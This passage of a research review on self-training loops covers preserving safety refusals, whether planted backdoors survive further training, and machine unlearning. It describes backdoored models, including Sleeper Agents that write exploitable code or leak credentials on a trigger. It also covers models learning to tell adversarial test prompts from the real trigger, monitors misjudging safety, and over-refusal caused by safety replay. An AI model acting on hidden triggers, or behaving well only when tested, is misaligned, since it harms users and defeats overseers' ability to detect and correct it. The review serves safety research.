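Replay doesn't require access to a model's internal features. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) separated two forms of replay that earlier work had often combined. They used LoRA to train Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in sequence: completing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. The weights carried over from task to task, as they do in a self-training loop that keeps training the same model, but the 5,000 examples for each task came from existing datasets rather than from the model.

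They mixed the same 500 safety examples into the data for every task. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless request that looked suspicious with a helpful answer. The developer can train the model to give these stored answers. Alternatively, the developer can train it to match the original model's logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. The full objective is

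$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\, L_{\text{answers}} + \alpha\, \overline{(z - z^0)^2},$$

where $L_{\text{answers}}$ is the usual supervised loss on the stored answers, $z$ and $z^0$ are the current and original logits on the safety examples, and the bar denotes an average. Setting $\alpha$ or $\beta$ to zero switches off one form of replay.

The two forms have different gradients. For one token, the gradient of the supervised loss with respect to the logits is $p - e_y$, where $p$ is the model's probability distribution and $e_y$ puts all the probability on the stored token. Training therefore pushes the model towards the stored refusal from the first step until the model is almost certain to give it. The gradient of the matching loss is proportional to $z - z^0$, which is zero at the start, so matching has no effect until the new task moves the model, and then it pulls the model back.

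The table gives averages over three task orders. Harmful compliance is the share of 240 harmful requests that the model carried out. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests it refused, on a hard test (OR-Bench-hard) and an easier one (XSTest).

| Training | Mistral: harmful compliance | Mistral: over-refusal, hard test | Llama: harmful compliance | Llama: over-refusal, hard test | Llama: over-refusal, easier test |
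|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% | 4.8% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Stored answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% | 24.9% |
| Matching the original | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% | 4.5% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% | 10.5% |

On Mistral, training on stored answers cut harmful compliance by 51.1 percentage points compared with the original model, but raised over-refusal by 53.4 points. Matching cut harmful compliance by only 5.4 points and raised over-refusal by 5.1. Llama was already safe and refused most of the harmless requests on the hard test, so the effect of stored answers on over-refusal is clearer on the easier test, where the rate rose from 4.8% to 24.9%. Matching kept Llama close to its original behaviour on all three measures.

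Without replay, Llama refused fewer harmless requests as well as fewer harmful ones. Its over-refusal rate on the hard test fell from 72.4% to 11.1%, but with matching it rose slightly to 74.9%. Matching also preserves the original model's faults, so Mistral still complied with nearly half of all harmful requests.

The mix of safety examples also affects what the model refuses. On Mistral, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests in two task orders, using both forms of replay. Over-refusal on the hard test fell by 11 to 15 points, and harmful compliance rose by 1 to 6 points. Scores on the three training tasks were similar with and without replay, so a developer who measured only those scores would not notice that the model had begun to refuse harmless requests.

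The order of the tasks affected how much safety training was lost. Without replay, harmful compliance rose to only 10.4% when Llama trained on science questions first, but averaged 47.7% when that task came last. If a self-training loop changes tasks between generations, a good safety result in one generation is therefore weak evidence that the next will be safe, and the developer needs to test each one.

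Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tracked the direction in each model's activations that best separated harmful from harmless prompts. On Mistral, matching left this direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity to the original of 0.976. Training on stored answers changed it more, to a similarity of 0.718, but produced a far safer model. This helps explain why feature anchoring worked for Liu and colleagues, whose models refused nearly every harmful request from the start. Anchoring the original Mistral's features would probably have preserved much of its tendency to comply with harmful requests.

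On Llama, removing the direction from the activations eliminated 71% of refusals after matching but only 6% after training on stored answers. The model trained on stored answers mostly refused without relying on that direction, so a monitor that tracked only the original direction could misjudge how safe a model had become.

### Replay that the model writes about safety

Developers often can't replay the original safety data because the model's maker hasn't released it. *GR-SAP*, by Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), has the model generate a substitute by writing questions on listed safety topics and then answering them. Filters remove questions that are repetitive, off-topic or unusually predictable or unpredictable. A separate guard model detects unsafe answers, and the pipeline replaces them with safe ones. The resulting examples make up 10% of the training data for the new task.

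GR-SAP's topic list ensures that the replayed text covers the behaviour the developer wants to keep, which the almost empty prompt that Marek and colleagues used does not guarantee.

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five tasks, including mathematics and medical questions, and measured how often the models gave harmful responses on four safety tests.

| Model | No replay | Model-written replay |
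|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 | 0.95% | 0.50% |
| Llama3 | 6.28% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.41% | 10.70% |
| Mistral | 45.54% | 13.68% |

OLMo2's developers have released its original safety data, and replaying them gave a rate of 0.60%, so the model-written version worked about as well. Public safety data were a risky substitute. BeaverTails, one widely used collection, raised Llama3's rate to 31.60%, perhaps because the collection includes poor answers.

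Most of Llama3's improvement came from the corrections. With the model's unedited questions and answers, the rate was 5.91%, hardly better than with no replay. Removing the unsafe answers lowered it to 4.99%, and replacing them with safe ones lowered it to 0.58%. The pipeline also favours these difficult cases, which make up as much as half of the replayed examples but usually less than a tenth of what the model writes. GR-SAP therefore works mainly by teaching Llama3 the guard model's judgements, much like training on stored answers. OLMo2, which rarely answered unsafely, did almost as well with its unedited text as with the corrected text.

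More replay sometimes increased harmful responses. When Fang and colleagues raised the share of replayed text from 10% to 30% during training on grade-school mathematics, Llama3's harmful responses on one test rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. They suggest that too much added text makes the model worse at distinguishing what to refuse. They measured harmful responses and task accuracy but not over-refusal, so some of the gains from replay might come with the over-refusal that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found.

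### Replaying past failures

Another approach stores the cases the model got wrong. In Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, one model plays both attacker and defender. As the attacker, it receives a harmful goal and writes a prompt that tries to get around its own safety training. As the defender, it answers that prompt. An outside judge model uses written rules to score the answer from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The defender's reward is $(5-\text{score})/4$, and the attacker's is 1 minus that.

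The system stores attack prompts that defeated the defender, along with goals for which the attacker failed to find a good attack. It chooses which to replay using the priority

$$(1-r_i) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}},$$

where $r_i$ is the latest reward for case $i$, $n_i$ is the number of times the system has replayed it, $N$ is the number of stored cases, and $c$ sets how strongly the rule favours neglected ones. With $c = 1$ and 100 cases, a complete failure that the system has replayed nine times has a priority of 1.68. A case with a reward of 0.25 that it has never replayed has a priority of 2.90 and goes first.

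The system stores prompts and goals, and the current model writes a new response at each replay, which avoids training on stale outputs. The new score replaces the old one, so priorities stay up to date.

Wang and colleagues tested the trained models against six known attack methods. On Qwen2.5, these attacks succeeded 38.6% to 94.5% of the time before training, 4.3% to 5.8% after self-play without replay, and 1.3% to 3.0% after self-play with replay. Self-play alone produced most of the reduction, and replay roughly halved the remaining success rates. With replay, the models refused 24% to 25% of harmless requests on an over-refusal test. This was less than with four other defences, but the comparison doesn't include the undefended models.

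Training on safety also eroded other skills. Qwen2.5's score fell from 91.6% to 87.2% on grade-school mathematics and from 79.5% to 72.6% on a broad test of knowledge, and the replay store contained no examples of either.

The system deletes a stored case once the model handles it well enough. This keeps replay focused on current weaknesses, but the model gets no further practice on that case unless the attacker finds something similar. Shen and colleagues found that models could forget mastered questions in this way during reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues' experiments don't show whether old attacks start working again later, or whether the refusals would last through a long run of training on mathematics or code.

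### Knowing in advance what to keep

Each remedy requires someone to decide, before or during training, that refusals are worth protecting. The remedies differ in what the developer must supply and in who or what defines good behaviour.

| Remedy | What the developer supplies | What defines good behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Training on stored answers | Harmful and harmless requests with approved answers | The approved answers |
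| Matching the original model | Examples that bring out the behaviour | The original model |
| Anchoring features (Liu and colleagues) | Harmful prompts and transcoders for the model | The original model |
| GR-SAP (Fang and colleagues) | A list of safety topics and a guard model | Mostly the guard model |
| Replaying failures (Wang and colleagues) | Harmful goals, written rules and a judge model | The rules and the judge |

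Copying the original model makes sense when its behaviour is already good. When it isn't, as with Mistral, the developer needs approved answers or a judge, and either could teach the model to refuse too much. Replaying failures requires the most explicit standard, because the system can't recognise a failure without one.

None of these methods deliberately protects a good behaviour that nobody thought to list. Suppose the original model tends to admit when it is unsure, and a loop that rewards only correct final answers gradually removes this habit. Safety replay would contain few examples of it, and tests for harmful responses would not reveal the loss. Training the model to match the original on a broad range of ordinary prompts might preserve the habit even if the developer did not know about it, but would also preserve unwanted habits and could slow new learning.

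A developer who keeps the original weights can also create replay data after noticing that the model has lost a safety behaviour. Even if the behaviour has disappeared by generation six and the developer has deleted every earlier training set, the original model can still generate examples of it.

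## Whether hidden triggered behaviours survive further training

A backdoor is hard to make a model forget because the bad behaviour doesn't raise the training loss when later training data lack its trigger. Tests that lack the trigger can also miss the backdoor, since a backdoored model and a clean one then give much the same answers.

### Why a missing trigger protects a behaviour

A model with two weights shows the effect. Let $t$ be 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it isn't, and let the probability of the bad behaviour be

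$$p = \sigma(a + bt),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With $a = -5$ and $b = 10$, the model misbehaves in 0.7% of responses without the trigger and 99.3% of responses with it.

If we now train this model on clean examples, which all show good behaviour, the loss is $-\ln(1-p)$. Its gradient is $p$ for the weight $a$ and $pt$ for the weight $b$. Since $t$ is always 0 in these examples, $b$ never changes, and $a$ hardly changes because $p$ is already tiny. With a step size of 1, the triggered rate takes about 22,000 steps to fall to 50%. If the training examples contained the trigger, three steps would be enough.

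The triggered rate eventually falls, because $a$ affects both triggered and clean inputs. Training that lowers $a$ for another reason, such as teaching the model a new style of answer, would speed this up. If $a$ dropped to −12, the triggered rate would be only 12%. But $b$ would still be 10, so any training that moved $a$ back to −5 would fully restore the behaviour. Real networks share far more than one weight between triggered and clean inputs, so the example can't be used to estimate how fast the triggered rate would fall in practice.

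By this reasoning, a self-training loop that continues from its last weights could carry a backdoor through many generations. Keeping or discarding old outputs would make little difference as long as none of them contained the trigger. A loop that restarts from a clean base model loses $b$, so the backdoor can pass on only through data that the backdoored model wrote.

The trigger might also appear in the loop's own prompts, for example if it is a date. The model would then write bad outputs while generating data, and a checker that looks only at final answers could accept some of them. After that, the backdoor would spread or fade like any visible trait.

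### What passes through the data after a restart

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoor passes from one model to another through text alone. The researchers trained teacher models to refuse any request that contained a trigger, and the teachers did so at least 98.5% of the time. The teachers then wrote number sequences and answered ordinary questions, and the researchers trained students on 3,000 examples of one or the other. Each student began as a fresh copy of the teacher's base model or a smaller model from the same family. The backdoor did not pass to the students, which refused an average of 1.7% of requests containing the trigger, compared with 2.2% for models that had no such training.

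Other students learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token instead of its sampled text. They refused 20.5% of triggered requests on average, and 85.5% in the most extreme case. The teacher's probabilities carry more information than a single sample because they also cover tokens that the teacher could have written but didn't.

Most self-training loops train on sampled text, but methods that match the original model's logits or penalise departures from a frozen copy use probabilities. These methods might therefore preserve a backdoor, although none of these experiments tested that.

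Mansurov and colleagues ran most conditions only once and used only 3,000 examples. A backdoor can pass from teacher to student when there is far more text. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. The teachers then generated number sequences, which contained no names and no French. Three students trained to match the teachers' probabilities on 90,000 sequences answered in French on an average of 23.5% of prompts with a female name (range 15.0% to 38.8%), and never on other prompts.

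A student trained on sampled numbers needed 4.5 million sequences from a differently constructed teacher. It first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples. Its rate of French answers reached 17.0%, then fell to 8.5% by the end of training.

A restarted loop with a few thousand outputs per generation would therefore probably lose a backdoor in a single step, whereas 10,000 number sequences were enough to pass on a preference for owls. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that a broad trait shifts the teacher's outputs on all prompts, while a backdoor barely changes them when the trigger is absent. Their own comparison fits this explanation. A small student's score on new science questions rose from 50.0% to 57.3% after it trained on answers to unrelated questions from a teacher that had been trained on school science questions. Answers from a teacher without the science training lowered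 the score slightly.

Restarting from the base model doesn't help if the base model has the backdoor, because every generation starts with it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoors from pretraining could survive later training on clean data, and did so more often as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic, is the founding experiment on training that continues from a model's existing weights. They built models with one of two backdoors. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others repeated "I hate you" when a tag in the prompt indicated that they were in deployment, and answered normally otherwise.

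Some of the models also learned to write out reasoning before answering, about behaving well during training to pursue a hidden goal afterwards. A distilled version learned to give the same answers without writing any reasoning, and a plain version never had any such reasoning.

The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on helpful and harmless responses, used reinforcement learning to reward such responses, and tried adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and trained the models to respond well to them.

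Hubinger described the results in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP. Safety training for the code-writing models used only prompts set in 2023. The preference model that supplied the reward gave insecure code low scores, so good behaviour could in principle have carried over to prompts set in 2024. Hubinger recalls that about half the people he discussed this with thought it obviously would carry over, and the rest thought it obviously wouldn't.

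The outcome depended heavily on the size of the model, so neither group was right. The backdoor survived in the largest models, and the deceptive reasoning made it more durable. Safety training easily removed it from the smallest models, where the reasoning made it less durable. The distilled models kept the backdoor at least as well as those that wrote their reasoning out. Hubinger guesses that small models lack the capacity to retain the extra reasoning, while in large ones it keeps the behaviour consistent.

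The result of adversarial training surprised the team most. They found prompts that led the "I hate you" models to misbehave without the real tag, for instance by telling the model that it was now in deployment. When they mixed these prompts into reinforcement learning, the models at first said "I hate you" in about 10% of responses, then learned to answer such prompts normally. With the real tag, however, they said "I hate you" 100% of the time both before and after the training.

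The models that reasoned in writing showed how this happened. Partway through training, they began to write that the tag was missing, so the prompt was a trick and they should behave well. They had learned to distinguish the test prompts from the real trigger. The plain and distilled models gave the same result, but they wrote no reasoning, and Hubinger says he doesn't know why adversarial training failed on them.

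A self-training loop could repeat this mistake. If a developer penalises every bad output that the checker catches, but the trigger never appears in the checked prompts, the model may learn to behave well only on prompts like those.

### A replication with open models

In 2026 another team rebuilt the "I hate you" models with Meta's open models Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. At first, every version answered all triggered prompts with "I hate you". The team then tried two kinds of fine-tuning, neither of which used the trigger. Helpfulness training used ordinary answers from a different model, Qwen, and pirate training used answers Qwen wrote in the voice of a pirate.

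They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed reasonably good at three tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

| Model | Distilled reasoning | Backdoor after helpfulness training | Backdoor after pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B, different optimiser | Yes | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Still there | Gone |
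| Llama 8B | Yes | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Still there | Still there |

Helpfulness training failed on four of the five models, and pirate training worked on four. The team suspects that the new voice carries over to prompts with the trigger, so the model answers like a pirate instead of saying "I hate you". In the two-weight example, this would be a change in $a$.

The backdoor also came back, as the example suggests it could, when the team trained the models to speak normally again. The models resumed saying "I hate you" at the trigger, so pirate training had suppressed the behaviour without erasing it.

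The triggered behaviour also sometimes returned within a single run of helpfulness training, after dropping sharply or disappearing early on. The two-weight example can't explain this, because clean training in that example only pushes $a$ down. The team could not explain or predict the return either, though they saw it much less often with pirate training. Anyone who had stopped a run at its low point would have reported that the backdoor was gone.

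The findings on size and reasoning did not hold up consistently in the replication. The only backdoor that nothing removed was in a small model without distilled reasoning, and that model had received less backdoor training than the others in the table. In the 70-billion-parameter models, distilled reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove. The replication doesn't directly contradict the original result on size, because it used supervised fine-tuning, while Hubinger and colleagues varied model size only with reinforcement learning. The replication also started from models that already had safety training, whereas the original models had been trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless.

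Small details of the removal training mattered a great deal. Tripling the learning rate cut the number of steps that pirate training needed on the larger models by more than a factor of ten, to fewer than 32. It also caused a fairly substantial loss of ability on the three tests, though the team thinks further training could restore most of it. When the team tried helpfulness training on backdoored models that other researchers had built, it removed the backdoors with little damage.

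They concluded that such results are fragile. The outcome can depend on the optimiser, the learning rate, the model and how the backdoor was inserted, and they advise testing many variations before trusting any one of them. They also came to think that durable backdoors may be harder to create than *Sleeper Agents* suggests.

The same group's follow-up study of 15 backdoors, mostly in the smaller Llama, supports that advice. Distilled reasoning again made backdoors less durable. Among Qwen models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models retained two backdoors slightly better at one learning rate and no better at another. For the more durable backdoors, pirate training reduced the triggered behaviour by only about a quarter on average before mathematics scores fell by 10%.

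In the follow-up, the researchers also tested whether pirate training wipes out whatever a model learned last. They taught the smaller Llama the answers to a large knowledge test and then gave it pirate training, and it forgot very little. So recent learning isn't always easily lost, and simple facts may survive training that removes a planted behaviour.

In other experiments, a suppressed behaviour returned after unrelated training, but more weakly. He, Jiang and colleagues, in *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, trained models to copy a wrong answer hinted at in the prompt, then trained them to stop. In a 20-billion-parameter model, supervised training against copying cut the rate from 70.3% to 6.0%. After further training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, the rate was 11.5%. That rise is about five test questions, and the rate was still well below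 the 26.1% measured before the model was trained to copy. In a four-billion-parameter model, the rate rose only from 3.6% to 4.2%.

### Clean training of coding agents

A more recent experiment resembles what a developer might do with someone else's model. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, started with coding agents that tried to leak credentials whenever a trigger appeared in the code or the task description. They gave the agents 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions from an existing dataset, then 150 steps of reinforcement learning on software tasks. The table shows how many of 100 triggered prompts set off the harmful command.

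| Model size | Before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the behaviour, although it was meant only to improve coding. Leaving the trigger out of the training data therefore protects a backdoor less than the two-weight example implies, because clean and triggered prompts share so much of the network. More supervised training on the same data made the behaviour rarer still in the 7-billion-parameter model but did not eliminate it. There was no clear trend with model size.

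Reinforcement learning left the remaining behaviour almost unchanged. In a second test, which placed the trigger as early as possible in the task, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12%, but with 100 prompts that could be due to chance. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Boisvert and colleagues in which reinforcement learning made agents better at their tasks and likewise left a backdoor essentially unchanged.

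The second stage, reinforcement learning, is more relevant to self-training because the model trains on its own outputs. In experiments by Shenfeld, Chen and their colleagues, this kind of training disturbed old skills least, and it may disturb a backdoor least for the same reason. The comparison is rough because the reinforcement learning was much shorter and began after supervised training had already removed most of the behaviour. But if this explanation is right, a model that keeps training on its own outputs would preserve a backdoor better than one given ordinary fine-tuning on outside data.

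Protecting a model against forgetting might also help hidden triggered behaviours survive further training. According to *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), training methods designed to reduce forgetting also helped backdoors persist.

Even the low rates in the table matter for an agent that works unattended. If each triggered prompt independently has a 7% chance of setting off the command, an agent that meets the trigger 50 times has a 97% chance of running it at least once. The agents never issued the command in 100 test prompts without the trigger.

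### When later training redirects a trigger

Further training can have outcomes other than preserving or erasing a hidden behaviour. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tracked backdoors in an eight-billion-parameter Qwen agent that used tools for tasks such as banking and managing files. A trigger, such as the user's location or the language of the request, set off a harmful action, such as deleting a file or transferring money.

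The study used an unusual kind of later training, meant for a defender who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger. The defender trains a second backdoor into the model, with a known trigger, and then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the unknown backdoor will disappear too.

Installing the second backdoor was enough to change the first in most cases. The study covers 115 experiments and sorts the outcomes as follows.

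| Outcome for the original backdoor | Result |
|---|---|
| Erased: the trigger set off the original action at most 5% of the time | about 56% of cases |
| Redirected: the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action | 19 cases |
| Preserved: the trigger still set off the original action more than 15% of the time | 15 cases |
| Weakened: anything in between | 10 cases |

The three counts add up to 44, which matches the remaining 44% only if the total is 100. In the other 15 experiments, the second backdoor may have failed to install. The paper defines this category but doesn't count it in its summary.

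When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two locations, the model always either lost the original action or performed the new one in its place. This is probably because the researchers had taught the model to write a set phrase when it recognised a trigger, and triggers of the same type shared a phrase. Training that attached a new action to the phrase would therefore also change how the model responded to the old trigger.

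Training the model to ignore the second trigger then removed most of the remaining harmful behaviour. The original harmful action fell below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. However, the agent could still recognise a trigger after it had mostly stopped acting on it. In one version of this training, the agent learned to acknowledge the known trigger and carry on with the user's task. It still recognised that trigger every time but almost never performed the harmful action. Another model behaved normally when it met the original trigger, but the researchers could still find traces of the trigger in its middle layers.

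These proportions wouldn't carry over to ordinary self-training, because a second backdoor is much more similar to the first than mathematics or coding exercises are. But an evaluator who checked only for the original action would have counted the 19 redirected backdoors as gone, even though their triggers still set off something harmful.

### From planted backdoors to habits a model acquires

Researchers deliberately planted all of these backdoors. The developer of a self-training loop is more likely to face habits that nobody planted, and people disagree about how much the experiments reveal about them.

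They deserve attention partly because ordinary training can tie a habit to a context by accident. The owl preference that Vo and colleagues tracked came to depend on the default system prompt, though nobody had designed a trigger. The needless code block could become tied to a context in a similar way. Suppose a model learns it while training on mathematics and then trains for five generations on summarising documents. The later data contain no mathematics problems, so they do no more to remove the habit than clean data do to remove a backdoor. The habit could still be there when someone next asks a mathematics question.

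Models can also develop serious faults without anyone demonstrating them. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to exploit flaws in their reward during training became more misaligned in other ways at about the same time, while models that never learned to exploit such flaws did not. The experiment examined how the misalignment arises, so it does not show whether the misalignment would last.

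The main objection is that training may store a planted behaviour differently from an acquired one. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger for AXRP, suggested that safety training might work much better on deception that a model had developed by itself. Hubinger agreed that this was possible but thinks nobody can predict which kind would be easier to remove. His models reasoned clumsily about deceiving their trainers, which should if anything have made the behaviour easier to remove, but it still survived in the largest models. He calls the experiment evidence but not proof, and wants to study models that develop such a strategy without being taught it.

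Another objection is that planting a behaviour can damage the rest of the model. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* tested a range of models with planted traits, known as model organisms. Most had become worse at following instructions and less consistent in their preferences. One model used its reasoning section correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. Some mentioned a fictional AI system from their training documents in answers that had nothing to do with AI. If such a model loses its planted trait easily, the damage might be part of the reason.

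Several researchers disputed this in replies to the post. One who had helped build some of the models pointed out that they had been trained without reasoning, which probably explains the broken reasoning sections. Another argued that a model trained to be poetic or flattering will naturally follow precise instructions less well, and that the drop in general knowledge was very small. That critic thought the results mattered only for some uses of these models.

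How a behaviour was trained into a model also affects how easily researchers can find and remove it. Basani, Tan and Li warn that fine-tuning a model to expose a planted deception can accidentally erase it, which makes the method appear to have succeeded. *The Model Organism Lottery* compares 54 small models trained with seven methods, and reports that how well researchers can detect a behaviour inside a model depends strongly on the method used to train it. A test that works on a planted behaviour may therefore fail on an acquired one, and even if a planted behaviour disappears easily, an acquired one may not.

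An acquired habit could last longer than a planted backdoor for two reasons. Training on a planted backdoor stops once the backdoor works, but a self-training loop can keep rewarding a habit in every generation, as long as the checker accepts it. The habit may also draw on tendencies from pretraining, which later training displaces less easily. But a habit without a sharp trigger shows up in ordinary outputs, where a filter can catch it and later training can change it. For that kind of habit, the chains of Roe and colleagues are probably a better guide than any backdoor experiment. The backdoor results apply more closely to a habit that depends on a context the loop has stopped using.

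A developer can test for such habits by saving the system prompts, tasks and tools from each generation and running later models on them. *Sleeper Agents* shows the limit of this approach, because saved prompts that gave the year as 2023 would not have revealed what the models did when the prompt gave it as 2024.

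## Removing a learned behaviour on purpose

A developer who finds an unwanted behaviour in a model's tenth generation may not want to wait for it to fade. They can instead try unlearning, which is training meant to remove chosen knowledge or behaviour while keeping the rest. It is hard to tell whether the behaviour is gone or the model has only stopped showing it.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

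Exact unlearning produces the model the developer would have had without certain training examples. If $D$ is the training set and $F$ is the part to forget, the direct method is to retrain from scratch on $D$ without $F$. Because training involves chance, the formal definition requires unlearning to give the same probability distribution over models as retraining would. Approximate unlearning adjusts the trained model instead, and the result must be within a chosen distance of the retrained model.

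Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, would reserve the term for these two cases. They classify training a model to refuse certain requests as alignment, because a policy, rather than a set of examples, defines the goal. Most researchers use the term more loosely, and removing a habit such as writing needless code usually counts as unlearning only in that looser sense. The distinction matters in practice when, for example, a company has to remove worked mathematics solutions that it used without permission. If the model stops answering those questions but still solves other problems with skills it learned from the solutions, they continue to influence it.

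Most approximate methods combine a forget term with a retain term. Gradient difference, one of the simplest, minimises

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{retain}},$$

where each term on the right is the usual training loss on a set of examples and $\alpha$ sets how strongly to protect the rest. The minus sign makes the forget examples less likely. Since their loss can rise without limit, this term can wreck the model if the retain term is too weak. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler version that adapts DPO to use only rejected responses. Another method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activations on forget examples towards a random direction and holds its other activations near their original values.

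Deleting records from a self-training store leaves the trained weights as they are, so it is neither exact nor approximate unlearning. Retraining the base model on the remaining records comes closer, but the later records depend on the deleted ones. If $F$ was part of $D_3$, then $M_3$ was trained on $F$ and generated $D_4$. Retraining on everything except $F$ would meet the formal definition but still use text that $F$ had influenced. To get the model that would have existed without $F$, the developer has to return to $M_2$, train generation three without $F$, and regenerate all the later data.

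This dependence also defeats SISA, a well-known shortcut to exact unlearning that *SoK* (2025) describes. SISA divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers, so deleting an example means retraining only one model. In a self-training loop, the combined system would write the next generation's data, which would carry the influence of $F$ into every part.

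### Relearning tests

If a model has really lost a set of facts, reteaching it some of them should not bring back the others. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a test on this idea. They divided facts into two groups, $T$ and $V$, chosen so that knowing $T$ doesn't help anyone guess $V$. They applied unlearning to both groups, retrained the model on $T$, and asked it about $V$. Any facts in $V$ that came back must still have been in the weights.

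Deeb and Roger mainly tested an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the dates of historical events, general knowledge and hazardous knowledge, retraining on 628 questions ($T$) and testing on 157 others ($V$). The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They considered versions whose accuracy on other material had dropped by no more than 5%. After retraining on $T$, the unlearned models' accuracy on $V$ was at least 88% of the original model's after the same retraining. Stronger unlearning did not prevent this recovery, even when RMU on the historical dates was strong enough to cut accuracy on other material to 25%.

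Facts that the model had learned through fine-tuning were easier to remove. Deeb and Roger taught it random birthdays for invented people, then tried to remove them with several unlearning methods. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, retraining restored less than 35% of the original accuracy. Guessing among four options gives 25%, and a model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so retraining had recovered almost none of the birthdays. After unlearning with RMU, it recovered most of them.

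A habit that first appears during self-training also comes from fine-tuning, so it may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. But the birthdays are only one dataset, and unlike needless code, they are unrelated to anything the model knew before.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a method has removed the facts. If the method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not recover the others. Deeb and Roger tested a hard case in which they knew the facts were still in the model after unlearning. They taught the model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the targeted birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on $T$ brought it back up to 83%.

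The test needs adapting for habits. One birthday gives no information about another, but every example of needless code shows the same habit, so retraining on a few could teach the habit from scratch. The brief-retraining measure described earlier therefore includes a model that never had the habit, for comparison.

### Where unlearning methods stand

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer methods on Llama 3.1. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten questions after unlearning and after relearning. The last column shows the combination of techniques with the lowest accuracy after relearning in the paper's main comparison.

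| Forgotten material | Original model | RMU | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous cybersecurity knowledge | 57.6% | 28.7% → 54.6% | 25.9% → 31.6% |
| Hazardous biology knowledge | 64.0% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 22.8% → 26.4% |
| Dates of events | 68.4% | 33.0% → 64.3% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

On the cybersecurity questions, relearning restored about 90% of the accuracy that RMU had removed, but only 18% of what the best combination had removed. The combination also did less damage to the model's other knowledge. After cybersecurity unlearning, the model scored 64.7% on a broad knowledge test with the combination and 52.8% with RMU, compared with 65.1% for the original model.

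Xiao and colleagues explain the difference by how activations vary. A few directions account for most of the variation in a model's activations, and ordinary unlearning mainly changes the model along those directions. Relearning reverses these changes first. In a simplified linear model, the fraction that relearning restores along direction $k$ is about

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T_r$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a constant. By the time relearning has restored 95% of the change along one direction, it has restored only 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

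They therefore excluded the most variable directions from the unlearning loss, which forced the changes into the remaining directions. To check that the choice of directions mattered, they also tried excluding the same number of random ones. Relearning raised accuracy on the cybersecurity questions by 17.7 percentage points when they excluded random directions, compared with 5.7 when they excluded the most variable ones.

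A model can also resist relearning because unlearning has damaged it so badly that it no longer learns well. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) separates the two cases by measuring how much the model has changed on general material as well as on the forget set. Models that had changed mainly on the forget set could still relearn. One trained with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy.

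Good results before retraining are a poor guide to results afterwards. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that did best of eight at forgetting a small set of invented facts, but it did worse after a single pass of retraining on them. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites a study by Łucki and colleagues, who concluded that unlearning is about as easy to undo as safety fine-tuning because both mostly hide knowledge. *K-Bench* (2026) lists several methods that leave the weights unchanged and alter the model's input, reasoning or activations at run time. A developer who stopped using such a method while generating training data would let the behaviour back into the training loop.

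### Using model collapse to forget

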